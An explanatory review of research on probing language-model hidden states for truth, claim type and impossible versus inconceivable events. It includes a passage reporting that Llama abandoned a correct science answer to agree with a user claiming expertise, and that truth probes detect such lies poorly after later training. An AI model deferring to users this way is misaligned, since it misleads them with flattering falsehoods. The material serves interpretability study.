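The most direct comparison of definitional and empirical truth comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used about 1,200 statements of each of four types, half of them true:

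| Type | True example | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles" | "...four sides and four angles" |
| Empirical | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" | "...24 pairs of chromosomes" |
| Logical | "99 < 100" | "99 < 90" |
| Fictional | "Peter Pan can fly" | "Peter Pan cannot fly" |

A fifth set contained 4,000 short ethical examples, each with a description of an action and a judgment about whether it was wrong. For the other four types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true statements and turned them into false ones, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous items. They then presented each statement to Llama 3.3 70B as its own answer to a user who had asked for a fact. Llama hadn't chosen the words, but it processed them as part of its own reply, so the test is a little closer to testing claims that a model writes itself.

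Probes trained on one type of statement worked well on the others. A probe trained only on definitional statements separated true from false empirical ones with an AUROC of 0.99.

Some of this transfer could come from the word "not". The false statements include direct negations such as "Gravity is not the force that keeps planets in orbit", while the true ones probably contain "not" much less often. If a third of the false statements contained the word and no true ones did, a probe that detected only "not" would get an AUROC of

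1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.67.

That is well below 0.99, and Garg's results also make a purely verbal explanation unlikely. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written statements may contain other accidental cues.

Probes trained on the five types did not transfer to two kinds of lying, scoring only about 0.55 on both. In one dataset, Llama changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this second dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types, which is unsurprising because its labels were reversed.

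Later training partly caused the failure on the first kind of lying. Probes for factual truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models before that training, and 0.59 and 0.62 respectively after it. Later training can therefore change how a model represents a distinction internally as well as how it expresses it, though these figures concern giving in to users, not claim types.

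### Probes that look different but agree

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine can mislead because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it.

Suppose that two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. If the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, the weighted cosine is

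(1 × 100 × 1 − 3 × 0.01 × 3)/(100 + 0.09) = 0.998.

The two probes' scores will match on nearly every statement, because the quantity on which they differ hardly varies between statements. In the study, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Probes for definitional and empirical truth could therefore be nearly at right angles by the ordinary cosine and still classify statements the same way.

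### Removing what the types share

Strong transfer doesn't rule out further directions that work for only one type. To look for them, Ying and colleagues adapted a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. They trained a probe on all the datasets together and took its direction, v, scaled to length 1.
2. They removed that direction from every hidden state h by computing h − (h·v)v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).
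3. They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated the process several times.
4. They did the same for directions shared by some of the datasets, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional ones.
5. Finally, they trained probes on each dataset separately.

Most of the final probes were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others. The paper gives counts ranging from 4 to 22 for the number of shared directions found first. In a second experiment, the researchers used LEACE to erase the difference between true and false statements of one type. New probes trained on the other types still worked almost perfectly on those types, but some transferred less widely than before.

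Ying and colleagues conclude that models encode truth along a spectrum, from directions that work for all types of truth to directions that work for only one. The evidence for general directions is weaker than it looks. If a model encoded definitional truth only in the first number of its hidden state and empirical truth only in the second, a probe trained on both types could add the two numbers and seem to have found a general truth direction. The researchers mention this possibility.

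However, it can't explain the transfer from definitional to empirical statements. In the imaginary model, a probe trained only on definitional statements would ignore the second number and score 0.5 on empirical ones, rather than the observed 0.99. The two types therefore seem to share a real direction, or at least a very effective cue.

The type-specific directions may reflect something other than truth. One that works only for definitional statements might reflect how the model represents their truth, but it might also reflect their subjects or the way Gemini tends to make definitions false.

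### Small effects on answers

To find out whether models use these directions, the researchers added them to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B while it assessed answers to 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as two people's names. The measure was the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Type-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. If the correct answer started out four times as likely as the wrong one, it would become 4.2 times as likely with the type-specific directions and 3.7 times as likely with the general one. The effects were about twice as large when the model was already very confident of the correct answer, and very small when it gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

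The type-specific directions therefore steered answers better, but the comparison was uneven. All the questions were factual, and many of the type-specific directions came from factual datasets. The general direction also drew on examples where the model had given in to a user, and the direction specific to those examples did even more harm. The experiment doesn't show that a definitional direction affects definitional answers in particular.

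### A truth probe ignores type

All these probes separate true statements from false ones, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the model also encodes claim type. Imagine again a hidden state with two numbers, in which true statements lie on the right and definitional ones at the top. A truth probe measures only how far to the right a statement lies. It could work equally well on definitional and empirical statements whether or not the model encoded claim type in the height.

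Ying and colleagues' dataset would also be unsuitable for training a type probe. Its definitional statements often begin "A triangle is" or "An alphabet is", while many empirical ones contain names such as Paris. Some labels are also debatable. "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O" counts as definitional, although chemists had to discover it, and "Paris is the capital of France" counts as empirical, although French institutions make it true. Such labels would matter a lot in a study of type, though they do little harm in a study of truth.

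### Where truth directions stop working

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the topic the same and made the statements harder to check. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest statements are about which country a city is in. Harder ones add "not", join two such claims, or give the number of cities on a list that are in a given country. A separate set contains arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

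The probes' success depended on the layer. A probe trained on plain statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0. It had learned to detect something like whether the city and country match, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both versions well.

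Probes generalized less well when the task involved counting. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on longer sums, but they transferred very well to the simpler statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

A sum is true because of what the numbers and operations mean, while a city's location is an empirical fact. In this model, a truth direction transferred better between these two types of statement than from short sums to longer ones. The number of steps needed to check a statement seems to affect transfer more than the type of truth does, though Poulis and colleagues note that their harder statements are also longer. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

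The truth directions also depended on the prompt's instructions. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Ying and colleagues' argument implies that the angle alone proves little, but the probes' accuracy also fell sharply at some layers when they were trained with one prompt and tested with the other.

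An earlier study suggests that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
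| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

On one topic, the probes scored 1.0 with the trained Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 when its weights were random, so the pattern they found came from the model's training. However, Bao and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold, and they used only one layer for each model. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the model had not yet fully separated truth from the effect of "not". Later layers might have given better results for some of the smaller models.

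When a probe trained on one dataset fails to transfer to others, training on several datasets often helps. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three others. Joint training raised Mistral 7B's average from 0.39 to 0.81 but left GPT-2's at 0.50. A jointly trained probe may be combining several separate signals, as with Ying and colleagues' general direction.

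### Impossible and inconceivable events

Studies of strange events are more relevant to claim type, because they examine why a sentence can't be true. Cooling a drink with fire would break a law of nature, which people know about from observation. Cooling a drink with yesterday makes no sense, because of what "yesterday" means. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) calls the first kind of event impossible and the second inconceivable.

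They wrote 70 sets of phrases like these and asked 149 people to sort them into four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. The table gives an example from each category and the results for the category as a whole:

| Category | "Chilling a drink using..." | Sorted as intended | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
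| Probable | "ice" | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | "snow" | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | "fire" | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | "yesterday" | 83% | 4.2 |

People could usually tell impossible events from nonsense, but their likelihood ratings for the two didn't differ significantly. They must therefore have used something other than the likelihood they reported. They still labeled impossible events "nonsense" in 24% of their answers about them. Some phrases are hard to classify, such as "washing your hair with a rainbow", which could break a law of nature or the rules for using "wash".

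Language models separated the two categories by probability. Hu and colleagues measured how unexpected each ending was given the beginning of the phrase, using −log P averaged over the ending's tokens. In all five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, inconceivable endings were the most unexpected of the four categories, followed by impossible ones. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the categories. Word frequency can't explain the result either, because the inconceivable endings were more common in ordinary text.

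However, a model can give an impossible sentence a high probability because its words are related. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that models could give "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". The first sentence is impossible and the second only unlikely, but brakes are more closely related to cars than explorers are. Under some conditions, every model tested did worse than chance at giving the possible sentence the higher probability.

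*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found hidden states more reliable. The researchers took pairs of sentences from Hu and colleagues' phrases, subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences. The sentences in a pair share most of their words, so the subtraction cancels much of what they have in common. The average gives a direction, such as from impossible to probable, and the researchers could then compare how far along it two new sentences lay.

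In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or beat sentence probability on three other datasets. They also told apart sentences in pairs designed to mislead, such as "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. Results for smaller models were mixed. A direction isn't always better than probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained to recognise ungrammatical sentences beat probability at that task but did worse than probability at recognising implausible sentences.

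Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict people's judgements. They fitted a simple model to people's answers about some sentences, using each sentence's position along three directions, and then predicted the answers for a sentence they had left out. The table shows the share of people who judged an event possible and the predictions based on Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to..." | People | From directions | From sentence probability |
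|---|---|---|---|
| "clean a car" | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| "clean a cloud" | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| "stay awake for 5 days" | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| "stay awake for 5 years" | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions gave three numbers per sentence and probability gave only one, but three random directions also did worse than the chosen ones. In early tests, adding a direction while a model wrote sometimes changed its output roughly as intended. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 2B normally continued with words like "spoon", but with the direction for inconceivable events added, its continuations included "smile". Other attempts failed, and Llama 3.2 3B still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat.

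The distinction between impossible and inconceivable is closest to the line between empirical and definitional claims, but it has the weakest support. None of the three other datasets contains both categories, so Lepori and colleagues could test this direction only on further phrases by Hu and colleagues. The inconceivable ending in those phrases is always an abstract or non-physical noun, such as "a sigh" or "applause", so a direction that detected only abstract nouns would do well on them. Such a direction would also produce the match that Lepori and colleagues found with people's ratings of how easy a sentence is to picture.

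Inconceivable events also differ somewhat from definitional falsehoods. "A triangle has four sides" is false by definition but uses each word normally, whereas "chilling a drink using yesterday" is closer to a misuse of words. A model could detect the misuse without being able to identify which ordinary sentences are true by definition.

### A fair test for definitional claims

A probe for claim type needs sentences whose topic and wording don't reveal the type, because it can easily rely on those cues instead. Even when Sahoo and colleagues kept only two benchmarks with the same number of answer options, a probe distinguished the two almost perfectly, presumably from vocabulary and subject matter.

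One remedy is to use the same property in both types of claim. "Vixens are female" is definitional, while biologists had to discover that worker bees are female. "Hermits live alone" and "tigers live alone" differ in the same way. Each subject should also appear in both types, so the set would need sentences such as "vixens give birth in spring". Otherwise the probe could learn that sentences about vixens are definitional.

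A stricter version would keep the sentence the same and change the definition. Suppose that a prompt contains a weather report in which every heatwave lasted at least three days and also led to a red warning. The report defines "heatwave" either by its length or by the warning:

| | Defined as a hot spell of at least three days | Defined as a hot spell with a red warning |
|---|---|---|
| "Every heatwave lasted at least three days" | Definitional | Empirical |
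| "Every heatwave led to a red warning" | Empirical | Definitional |

Neither the sentence nor the definition alone shows whether a claim is definitional or empirical, so the probe has to use the relation between them. Both versions of the report should mention length and warnings equally often, or the probe could succeed by detecting repeated words. All four claims are true, so the probe cannot rely on truth to separate the types. The tester should also add false claims of both types.

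The tester would then train the probe on some topics and test it on others, at several layers, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, as Garg recommends. Since a question about correctness can change truth directions, the tester would also record hidden states both with and without a question about claim type. If the probe still worked, the tester could move the hidden state from "definitional" towards "empirical" and ask the model whether checking the claim would require the weather records. The answer should change from no to yes, but the model should still judge the claim to be true.
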